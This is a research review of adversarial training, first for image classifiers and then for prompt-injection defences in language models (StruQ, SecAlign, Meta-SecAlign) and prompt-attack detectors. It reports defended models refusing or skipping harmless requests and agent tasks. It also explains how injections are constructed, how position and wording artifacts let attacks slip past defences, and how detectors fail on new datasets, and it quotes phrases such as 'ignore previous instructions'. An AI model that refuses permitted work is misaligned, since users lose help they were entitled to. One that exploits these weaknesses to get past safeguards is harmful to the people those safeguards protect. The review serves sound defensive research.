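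Their explanation again starts from a linear model. One input dimension determines the class, with r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and all other dimensions contain random noise. The attack can move a picture by ε towards the other class along the informative dimension, so training on the attack amounts to training on examples at r/2 − ε and −(r/2 − ε). With r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the distance of each class from the midpoint shrinks from 6 to 1.5.

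If there are fewer examples than noise dimensions, the noise can also separate the training examples by chance. The classifier therefore gives more weight to the noise as the informative dimension shrinks. Clarysse and colleagues prove that in this setting the error under attack rises steadily with the training budget. They split this error into two sources:

error under attack ≤ error on clean inputs + share of predictions that the attack changes

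Adversarial training reduces the share of changed predictions, but it can raise the error on clean images by more than that reduction. This happened with a ResNet50 trained on 20 bird pictures. For attacks with light, adversarial training did harm with fewer than 200 pictures and helped with more. For motion blur, it already helped with 50.

With few examples, weaker attacks during training gave better results, so the usual advice to train on the strongest available attack also failed here, even though the collapse of one-step training seems to support it. Clarysse and colleagues pasted the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so the extra errors probably didn't come from a link between bird and background. But the mechanism resembles the one in the linear model by Moayeri and colleagues. An attack makes the genuine feature less useful during training, and the model shifts weight to something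 the attack affects less.

### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Training on attacked images can also improve a network's accuracy on clean and altered pictures, as Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* with a method called AdvProp. They suspected that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images because batch normalisation, a common network component, mixes the different distributions of clean and attacked images.

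Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network by their mean and variance over a batch of images. If half the images in the batch are attacked, these statistics describe neither half well. AdvProp therefore uses one set of normalisation layers for clean images and another for attacked ones, and trains all the other layers on both. After training, the developer discards the normalisation layers for attacked images.

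The table compares three ways of training EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier. The two methods that use attacks train on clean and attacked images together, with a multi-step attack of at most 4 brightness levels.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Attacks with shared statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs), accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
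| Stylized-ImageNet (original textures removed), accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and similar damage), error score | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |

On EfficientNet-B7, the separate statistics helped little on clean images but more on the altered and difficult ones. They mattered more for ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points with shared statistics and rose by 0.4 with AdvProp's separate ones. Xie and colleagues attribute EfficientNet-B7's good results with shared statistics to the stronger network and to an attack much weaker than the 16-level attacks common in earlier work.

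These gains don't contradict the findings on backgrounds. None of the four test sets systematically puts objects in front of another class's background, and the damage in ImageNet-C leaves the usual link between object and background intact. AdvProp also aims at accuracy rather than resistance to attacks, and it keeps clean images in the training data. It does show that training on attacks doesn't have to lower clean accuracy. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) notes that the method requires significantly more computation for training.

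### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify pictures without training on the specific classes. Earlier attempts had briefly fine-tuned an already trained CLIP model on attacked ImageNet pictures, which greatly lowered its performance on clean images. Training on attacked images from the start made CLIP much more robust and preserved its ability to handle new classes. Larger models that use it to process images also benefited. But good accuracy on new classes doesn't show how much a model relies on backgrounds, because most ordinary photographs show objects in their usual settings. Measuring that reliance would require a test with swapped backgrounds, like the one for the 20 ImageNet classifiers.

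*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examined smaller attack budgets and found conditions under which perturbations can improve performance after a distribution shift. Moayeri and colleagues had already found that a few L∞-trained networks relied less on backgrounds than ordinary ones, a result their theory doesn't explain. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always cause this harm, which depends at least on the kind of attack, its budget and the strength of the background clue. The training data may matter more than any of these. *Corner Cases* cites Singla and Feizi, who found that a model's reliance on spurious features depends more on the data than on the training method.

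## Language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection

Developers adversarially train language models to resist prompt injection by inserting simulated injections into ordinary training examples and fine-tuning the models to answer as if the injections weren't there. Two widely studied methods, StruQ and SecAlign, stop nearly all simple attacks. But models trained with them sometimes fail to answer harmless requests, and researchers disagree about how common this is and what causes it.

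False refusals are an older problem. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They found that some chat models trained to refuse harmful requests also refused many of these questions. StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to complete the task it was given and ignore instructions from anyone else, rather than to refuse.

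### How StruQ and SecAlign build their training data

Both methods divide the input into an instruction field, which the developer controls, and a data field for outside text such as an email or a web page. The model should follow instructions only in the instruction field. To create a training example, a program takes a task from Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers, and adds the instruction from another randomly chosen task to the end of the first task's data. For example, if the instruction asks for a Python function and the data describes the function but ends with "Do dinosaurs exist?", the desired answer is still the function.

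*StruQ* leaves half the training examples unchanged and appends only an injected instruction to a quarter. In the last quarter, it puts a fake answer and fake field markers before the injected instruction, so that the first task seems finished. Examples without a data field always stay unchanged. Training then makes the desired answer more likely.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that this isn't enough, because a language model can make the desired answer more likely without making the attacker's answer much less likely. They therefore give the model both answers and minimise

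−log σ( β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x) ] )

Here x is the input with the injection, y_w is the answer to the real instruction, and y_l is the answer to the injected one. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, π₀ is the probability it assigned before training, σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of y_l by 30 and leaves the probability of y_w unchanged, the loss falls to 0.05.

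SecAlign uses plain instructions in 90% of its examples and fake answers in the other 10%. It skips tasks without a data field, so every training input contains an injection.

Attackers who used automated searches to find the most effective injection succeeded in 97% of cases against the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 45% against the StruQ version and 8% against the SecAlign version. On a standard test of answer quality, StruQ lowered this model's score by about 4.5 points, and SecAlign didn't lower it. But the prompts in that test have a single instruction in the usual field, so the test doesn't measure how a defended model handles less typical prompts.

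### What the simulated attacks have in common

In both recipes, the injection always comes at the end of the data, just before the model's answer. AddSent has the same kind of artifact, since its distractors always came last in the paragraph. At least two rules fit such training data.

| Input | Rule: disregard instructions in the data field | Rule: disregard an instruction at the end of the input |
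|---|---|---|
| Injection at the end of the data (as in training) | Does the real task | Does the real task |
| Injection at the beginning of the data | Does the real task | May obey the injection |
| System message followed by the user's request, no data | Does what the user asks | Disregards the user |

The main security tests for both methods also placed the injection at the end, because that position favours the attacker. Their results couldn't show which of these rules a model had learned.

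These two recipes don't fit well with Li and colleagues' description of training data for such defences as mostly explicit attacks, such as orders to ignore earlier messages. *StruQ* includes handwritten "ignore" sentences, but its main training recipe doesn't use them, and the injected instructions are ordinary tasks. The fake field markers are a clearer artifact of wording, since they appear only in attacks.

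The topics are also broad, because Cleaned Alpaca covers many kinds of everyday tasks. But the examples are single exchanges, so a model never practises using tools over several steps during this training.

### Two harmless questions in one prompt

Li and colleagues tested whether defended models refuse harmless text more often when it comes late in a prompt, or when it contains a word associated with attacks, and whether they do worse on topics missing from the defence data. Each of the three tests was meant to vary one feature of harmless prompts.

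To test the first hypothesis, they put two randomly paired questions from the same benchmark in one prompt and scored each answer separately. The table gives refusal rates for MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Model | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
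| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

Because the pairs were random, question difficulty can't explain the large differences between the first and second positions. The refusals also lowered accuracy. Llama-3 with StruQ answered 60% of the first MMLU questions correctly but only 5% of the second.

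Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they couldn't extract a valid answer from the output. A model that answers the first question and then stops therefore counts as refusing the second, even if it never declines to help. Since the original recipes teach models to ignore injected instructions, this training would more naturally lead a model to leave a question unanswered than to refuse explicitly.

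The paper is inconsistent about how the undefended models were tested. Its main text says that both defended and undefended models were tested on single questions and on pairs, but its appendix says that the figures for undefended models are results for single questions. If the appendix is right, the table doesn't show how the undefended models handle pairs. This inconsistency doesn't affect the difference between first and second place within each defended model.

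A further test used 173 prompts with five MMLU questions each. Mistral with StruQ answered the second and later questions far less often than the first, while undefended Mistral answered all five at a steady rate. If the StruQ model had ignored only the end of the prompt, it should still have answered the second, third and fourth questions. It seems to have learned to do the first task and ignore whatever follows.

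### Where the second question stood

In the Llama-3 prompts, the system message asked for answers to both questions. The first question was in the user field, and the second was in a field called "input", which later versions of SecAlign reserve for untrusted data. The test therefore changed the field along with the position. Because these defences are supposed to ignore instructions in the data field, a model that had learned the intended rule might also have skipped the second question.

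The missing answers are still errors, because the instruction to answer was in the trusted system message. The data field holds material for the task, which can include questions. Hermon and colleagues found a similar problem: a model defended with SecAlign dropped sentences that it should have translated or edited. Such errors show that a model confuses material with commands, but not that it treats text as untrusted simply because it comes late.

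The choice of fields raises another doubt. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the original SecAlign used the user field for untrusted data and had no "input" field. Chen and colleagues warned that performance may drop unpredictably if the prompt format differs from the one used in training. Li and colleagues say they followed the prompting in the defences' own papers, but the format varies between those papers. If Li and colleagues tested a model trained on the original format, they put even the first question in the untrusted field.

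The Mistral prompts avoid the first problem because both questions were part of the instruction. The refusal rate still rose from 2.4% to 62.2% with StruQ and from 1.1% to 89.6% with SecAlign, so a question's placement in a different field can't be the whole explanation. SecAlign's original format for Mistral separates the instruction from the data with only a blank space. A model trained on it has to infer from the text where the data begins, and in its training examples a new question after the data was always an injection. Ignoring the second question would therefore be the behavior its training rewarded, even when the user needs both answered.

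### Moving the injection during training

SecAlign's own developers provide stronger evidence for a position artifact. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that the original recipe considerably harmed larger models, especially when they worked as agents, using tools over several steps to complete a task. In one example, the system message listed rules for using tools, and the user then asked the agent to read a file and adjust a rent payment. The defended model returned an empty answer. The input contained no injection and the user's request was in a trusted field, but the request came last.

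They then changed where the simulated injections went. About 45% of the training examples had the injection at the beginning of the data and 45% had it at the end. The remaining 10% used a fake answer, which has to come at the end. They also replaced the training answers, which came from an outdated model, with the model's own answers from before the defence training. The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. AgentDojo tests agents on tool use, and WASP tests them on web navigation.

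| Measure | Undefended | Injection at the end, own answers | Injection at either end, own answers | Injection at either end, old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| WASP tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% | 48.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 86.3% | 82.1% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| GPQA accuracy | 50.0% | 38.9% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

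The second and third columns differ only in where the training injections were placed. Moving half of them to the beginning raised the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by 69 percentage points and reduced security only slightly. This comparison tests the effect of position better than the paired questions do, because the training data changed while the test prompts stayed the same.

The last column shows that placement wasn't the only cause. With the old training answers, the model completed only 15.5% of AgentDojo tasks even though the injections varied in position. Chen and colleagues argue that training on another model's answers shifts the defended model towards a different style, which interferes with learning to resist injections. The model also did worse when trained on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, than when trained on its own. With GPT-5's answers, it completed 57.7%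 of AgentDojo tasks and more attacks succeeded.

Removing an artifact also doesn't explain why the defended model completed far more AgentDojo tasks than the undefended one, so something else about the fine-tuning must have helped. The new recipe places injections only at the two ends of the data, so it varies position less than AddSentDiverse did for reading comprehension. A model could learn to distrust both ends, although these benchmark results don't suggest that it did so to a harmful extent.

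### Attack-associated words

To test the second hypothesis, Li and colleagues planned to compare attack-associated words with neutral terms inserted into the same harmless prompts. They report that the attack-associated words increased rejections and the neutral terms didn't, but give no figures for the neutral terms.

The figures they do publish compare two different collections of harmless prompts. One has almost 4,000 ordinary prompts, and the other has 113 prompts from the NotInject test set, each containing three words associated with attacks. They also measured refusals by asking each model whether the text was a prompt injection and counting "yes" as a refusal, without checking whether the model would carry out the request.

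| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts called injections | Prompts with three attack-associated words called injections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 2.2% | 7.1% (8 of 113) |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% (14 of 113) |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 0% | 15.9% (18 of 113) |
| Mistral, undefended | 0.9% | 2.7% (3 of 113) |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% (17 of 113) |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0% |

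On the prompts with attack-associated words, the two defended versions of Llama-3 made six and ten more errors than the undefended model. Mistral with StruQ also labeled many ordinary prompts as injections, so the attack-associated words may have added only about four points to its error rate. Mistral with SecAlign made no errors on the prompts with those words. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 50%, comes from a separate detector, not a fine-tuned language model.

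Some of these models may therefore have learned a word artifact, but the evidence is much weaker than for position. The undefended Llama-3 also made more errors on the prompts with attack-associated words, so some of these errors came from earlier training or from other differences between the two collections. Publishing the results for the neutral terms would help separate these causes.

### Unfamiliar topics

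For the third hypothesis, Li and colleagues averaged accuracy on MMLU, GPQA and AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that none of the models solved. Llama-3's average fell from 31.6% without a defence to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign.

The paper describes these as results for questions asked one at a time. But three of the four averages for defended models almost exactly match the averages from the two-question prompts. For example, Mistral with SecAlign had an accuracy on pairs of 13.0% for GPQA, 17.3% for MMLU and 0% for AIME, which averages 10.1%. If the topic test reused those results, much of the drop comes from unanswered second questions, and the test provides little evidence about the effect of topics.

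The first question in each pair gives a fairer estimate. On MMLU, defended models' accuracy on first questions was 8 to 16 points lower than that of undefended models. Few answers were missing, so something other than refusals must have lowered accuracy. Llama-3 with StruQ also wrote much shorter answers, and Li and colleagues suggest that the model cut its reasoning short. That could happen on any topic, and the paper has no matching test on topics that the defence data covers.

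Meta-SecAlign is evidence against a strong topic effect. It was also trained on general instructions, yet its 70-billion-parameter version lost only 0.4 points on MMLU and 2 points on GPQA. It resisted injections in tool use and web navigation, which its defence training did not include.

### Agents that fail before seeing any outside text

Two of the same researchers, Li and Zhao, then tested defended models as agents on 97 AgentDojo tasks in *The Autonomy Tax* (2026). An agent chooses an action such as listing the files in a folder, receives the result, and chooses the next action. They added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the results, but they also separately analysed the first action, which the agent chooses after seeing only its instructions and the user's harmless request.

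| Model | Valid first action | Refusal | Unusable output | Tasks completed within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 97.9% | 0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
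| Mistral-7B with StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B with SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 1.0% |

Li and Zhao argue that an agent that fails early keeps failing until it runs out of steps, because the program asks it to try again and it makes the same mistake. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which completed one of 97 tasks. But Llama-3 with StruQ failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80%, so it evidently recovered from most of its early failures.

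The completion rates may be too high. For every model, the shares of tasks completed and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so no agent seems to have finished early with a wrong result. The undefended Llama-3-8B also scored well above the 59.8% that Chen and colleagues measured for an undefended model almost nine times its size. The two groups probably scored or ran the benchmark differently.

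Li and Zhao's version of StruQ was trained on text with special tags around instructions and tool results. A program written to read plain commands can't read one wrapped in tags, which could have caused many of StruQ's failures. Li and Zhao's program therefore removed the tags before reading each command. When they inspected unusable outputs by hand, they found mostly refusals, broken structure and commands that didn't follow the required form.

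That rules out the simplest version of the objection, but fine-tuning on other kinds of text may still have made the model lose its ability to write tool commands. The model would then be useless as an agent even if it hadn't learned to treat its inputs as suspicious. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the same model on the same tasks without the attacks. If it produced as many unusable commands, the attacks in the training data wouldn't be the cause.

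SecAlign's failures have a different explanation. Li and Zhao trained their own version on 30,000 preference pairs. In their example, a file contains an order to delete everything, and the preferred answer says that the model can't execute instructions from files. Under the original SecAlign, the preferred answer would list what the file contains, as the user asked. A model trained to refuse near attack-like text could easily come to refuse ordinary work with files, so the 47% refusal rate is stronger evidence against training on refusals than against SecAlign as published.

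### Harmless technical texts and missed attacks

Li and Zhao also measured false refusals on 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". Llama-3 refused 70.5% of them with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. Mistral refused 54.5% with StruQ and 36.1% with SecAlign.

Thirty of the texts use the words in general contexts, such as a setting that ignores spaces when comparing files, and 31 concern computer security. Llama-3 with StruQ refused about 70% of both groups. Llama-3 with SecAlign refused one of the general texts and 14 of the security ones. For example, it completed a request to override a timeout setting but refused one about bypassing certificate checks during software development. If it uses a shortcut, the trigger seems to be a suspicious word combined with a security topic.

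However, Li and Zhao chose the texts from a larger set because undefended models had completed them and defended models had refused them. The undefended models' rate of 0% therefore follows largely from the selection. Li and Zhao say they selected the texts to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often a defence fails in general. A better estimate of that rate would come from new texts of the same kind, written without knowing how the models respond.

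The same selection affects their figures for missed attacks. Of 289 attacks, the undefended Llama-3 failed to refuse 17.3%, the StruQ version 62.6% and the SecAlign version 73.3%. But 160 of the attacks were chosen because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one hadn't, and the other 129 because they had worked against several defended models. On Mistral, the StruQ version missed slightly fewer attacks than the undefended model, 82.0% compared with 87.2%, so even on this set the claim that these defences lower security doesn't hold for every model.

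Many of the test attacks are also not the kind that StruQ and SecAlign are meant to stop. These defences protect a well-meaning user from instructions hidden in outside text, but those attacks are harmful requests from the user, and refusing them depends on general safety training. The results suggest that defence fine-tuning may have weakened this earlier training, which would be a real drawback, but they don't measure how well the models resist prompt injection.

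### Why Meta-SecAlign did better

Meta-SecAlign is the main exception in Li and Zhao's results. It produced a valid first action in 94.8% of tasks, and they list its false-refusal rate as 0.2%, in the same table as the results for the 61 technical texts. The 0.2% fits one refusal among the 500 harmless prompts they used in another test of the same model. It can't come from the 61 texts, because one refusal would be 1.6%. The 500 prompts weren't chosen for being difficult, so the 0.2% can't be compared with StruQ's 70.5%. The 54.5% for Mistral with StruQ doesn't match a whole number of the 61 texts either.

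The valid first actions are more informative, because all the models faced the same tasks. Meta-SecAlign trains on attacks as SecAlign does, so training against injections doesn't by itself stop a model from using tools. It differs from Li and Zhao's versions of the other defences in several ways, including where the injections appear in the training examples, who wrote the answers and whether those answers are refusals. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered most, but Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the first two did.

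Li and Zhao still consider Meta-SecAlign unsuitable for agents. They argue that a developer has to know which text is malicious before putting it in the "input" field. But text belongs in that field because of where it comes from, so a developer can put every web page and tool result there without checking whether it is malicious. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent knows the source of each input. Li and Zhao's argument is stronger for text of mixed origin, such as an email that a user pastes into a request.

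When Li and Zhao did put attacks in the "input" field, the share of attacks the model failed to refuse fell from 32.0% to 20.4%, and false refusals on the 500 harmless prompts rose to 3.6%. Their trusted message told the model to process the request that followed, so the model was arguably following instructions when it obeyed the text in the "input" field. Meta-SecAlign is also meant to ignore injections rather than refuse them, so its refusal rate isn't a good measure of its success.

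### Larger models and newer training methods

The critical studies used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards. Chen and colleagues also tested Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3.6-27B, and again report a better balance of usefulness and security than with SecAlign. The original recipe had seriously damaged the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so greater capability alone doesn't prevent the position artifact.

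Newer methods change both the training signal and where the attacks are placed. Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) generate more varied injections and train a model to reason about each instruction it finds, so that it can reject malicious ones wherever they appear. *SecOPD* (2026) trains the defended model to match a teacher model that is given the task without the injection, so the attack doesn't affect the teacher's behaviour. This provides a more detailed training signal than a choice between two complete answers.

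On Qwen3.6-27B, an attack adapted to the defended model succeeded in 94.0% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. AgentDojo's tool-use tasks barely showed this difference, with attacks succeeding in 5.5% and 4.7% of cases, respectively. However, a model that ignored every late instruction could also have low attack success rates. Showing that SecOPD avoids the older artifacts would require testing it on harmless prompts that contain several requests, the last of them in a trusted field.

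## Prompt-attack detectors tested on datasets they were not trained on

Detectors that work separately from the language model can learn artifacts too. Several recent detectors almost perfectly label test prompts from the collections they trained on, but do much worse on prompts from elsewhere. The way developers assemble the training data explains at least part of the difference. They usually pool public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless prompts.

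### How pooling creates a shortcut

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include injections, requests for harmful content, attempts to extract secrets, and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training. For most tests, Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, of which six had only malicious prompts, five had only harmless ones, and six had both.

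In such a pool, anything that identifies the dataset can also indicate the label. The Enron dataset consists of 10,000 ordinary company emails. Mosscap consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and Fomin placed the same system message before each one. A detector can label both datasets correctly by recognising office email and that system message, without learning what an attack is.

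Based on the datasets' sizes and label shares, a detector that recognised only which dataset a prompt came from, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would classify about 90% of the pool correctly.

Fomin also trained a classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same information as the main detector, and 96.6% using another representation of the prompts. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. Some of this accuracy is unsurprising because the datasets differ in subject and purpose, and the result doesn't prove that a detector uses information about which dataset a prompt came from.

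### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin's detectors are linear classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it reads a text. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin took the 4,096 activations in the last layer at the end of the user's message. The detector multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of attack. Training the detector doesn't change the language model.

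Fomin compared two ways of testing:

1. In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher splits the whole pool at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test set. Every dataset appears in both training and testing.
2. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out, then repeats this for each dataset.

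The metric is AUC, the area under the curve that plots, at each alarm threshold, the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common attacks are.

The detector's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when it was tested on datasets left out of training. In pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt, it therefore ranked the harmless prompt as more likely to be an attack 4 times in 1,000 in the first test and 88 times in 1,000 in the second. With three other language models, AUC fell from at least 0.998 in cross-validation to between 0.829 and 0.920 on the left-out datasets.

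Part of this drop may come from the way Fomin combined the results. A dataset with only attacks has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. The pooled AUC compares attacks scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another, and their scores may not be on the same scale. The best alarm threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids pooling the datasets, but the result still depends on the threshold. For six datasets, Fomin could compare accuracy on the official test prompts after training on the same dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two accuracies were measured on different samples from each dataset.

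| Dataset | Share of attacks in Fomin's pool | Dataset included in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

When trained without the Enron dataset, the detector flagged 17.4% of the harmless Enron emails as attacks. This is probably because most of the remaining emails in the training data came from two collections of injections hidden in emails, so the detector learned to treat the email format as a sign of attack.

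Datasets with only one label can't explain the whole gap. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of labels, where knowing the dataset isn't enough to determine the label. The detectors must also have learned patterns in how each dataset's attacks differ from its harmless prompts.

### New datasets and new kinds of attack

Leaving a dataset out of training can remove an artifact, but it can also remove the only examples of a kind of attack. Mosscap and the tiny dataset that Fomin merged with it are the only collections of password-extraction attempts. A detector trained without them may miss such attempts even if it has learned no shortcut.

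When Fomin left a whole category out of training, rather than only the dataset being tested, accuracy on requests for harmful content fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on the other dataset of such requests had therefore helped the detector. For injections hidden in outside text, accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%, so training on two collections of them did little to help the detector recognise a third. For one of the three, LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when Fomin removed the other two.

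The detector's performance also depends on the language model that supplies the activations. On InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool results, it caught 98.9% of the attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B. A developer couldn't have predicted this from cross-validation, where the AUC was above 0.99 for both models.

### Measuring which features depend on one dataset

To look for the shortcuts themselves, Fomin trained another detector on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept, which individual activations seldom do. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for each token.

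Fomin then calculated how much of each feature's weight remained when a dataset was missing from training. The coefficient retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minimum over i of [ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ]

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight in the detector trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight in the detector trained without dataset i. If a feature's weight is 2.0 and stays at 1.8 or more whichever dataset is left out, its retention is at least 0.9. If the weight falls to 0.1 when one particular dataset is left out, retention is 0.05, even if leaving out any other dataset barely changes the weight.

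Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) met this definition for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) did for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it was 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

The formula takes the minimum, so it also flags genuine attack features that appear in only one dataset. Mosscap accounted for six of the flagged Llama features, more than any other dataset. A feature that responds to the repeated system message would be an artifact, and one that responds to attempts to obtain a secret would be genuine, but both would lose most of their weight without Mosscap, so retention doesn't distinguish them. Fomin found that the flagged features were active less consistently across datasets and separated attacks from harmless prompts less well, but a genuine feature of a rare kind of attack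 could have the same properties.

The measure can also miss artifacts. If several datasets contain the phrase "ignore previous instructions", leaving out any one of them hardly changes the weight of "ignore", and the word's retention stays close to 1. Leave-one-dataset-out testing also misses the artifact, because the phrase still predicts the label in the dataset left out. Fomin acknowledges that the test understates the problem when datasets share a method of construction.

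On datasets with both labels, removing the 14 flagged features lowered the average AUC only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently carried much the same information, so Fomin doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap. He uses retention mainly to give them less weight when explaining why a detector flagged a prompt.

### Fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to make the detectors depend less on the dataset. The table gives the change in overall performance on datasets left out of training.

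| Fix | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in inverse proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
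| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Removing the flagged features (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

The second fix, which removed the directions that identify the dataset, failed in the most informative way. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed performance by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about attacks. The format of a tool result may carry both kinds of information, since it marks a prompt as coming from InjecAgent and also shows that the text came from outside, where injections occur. Fomin didn't tune every method exhaustively, so better settings might exist.

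Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents. This is little reason to doubt the main result, since it shows Fomin's own detectors failing and Fomin doesn't offer a product as a remedy. The comparisons with other companies' detectors are less reliable. Fomin lists catching more hidden injections than Meta's Prompt Guard 2 at the same false-positive rate as a contribution, but the appendix shows that at Prompt Guard 2's rate of 0.4%, Fomin's detector catches 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 catches 37.3%. Fomin's detector does catch more than Meta's Llama Guard, with 60.4% against 27.4% at a false-positive rate of 3.0%.

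### Harmless prompts with attack-associated words

Testing a detector on a new dataset shows that it fails but not which artifact is responsible. Li and Liu's NotInject targets one artifact, using 339 harmless prompts written around words associated with attacks. A third of the prompts contain one such word, a third contain two, and a third contain three.

Granite's false alarms on this set rose with the number of such words, while LLaDA-Guard, the detector from *Safety Reconstructed*, raised none. Most detectors read the text and predict a label. LLaDA-Guard takes each label in turn, hides some of the words and measures how well a language model can restore them given that label. Its score for a text x is

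s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

and it flags the text if the score is above zero. Every word contributes to both terms, so "ignore" should have less influence than in a detector that needs only enough evidence to choose a label. One word can still decide the outcome if its probability differs greatly between the labels.

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect result on it. LLaDA-Guard's perfect result therefore doesn't show that it can recognise injections. It was trained on examples of harmful content, and its main benchmarks concern harmful content too. ShieldGemma also flagged nothing in NotInject, but two of its three sizes had an average F1 of only about 35% on six sets of harmful and harmless texts, probably because they flag so little.

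Results on NotInject also depend on the alarm threshold. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in another dataset. ProtectAIv2, the detector that flagged the programmer's question about ignoring a warning, then flagged 46% of the NotInject prompts. Two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%. The thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so an attack probability of 3% was enough to raise an alarm. Higher thresholds would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

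### Training on harmless look-alikes

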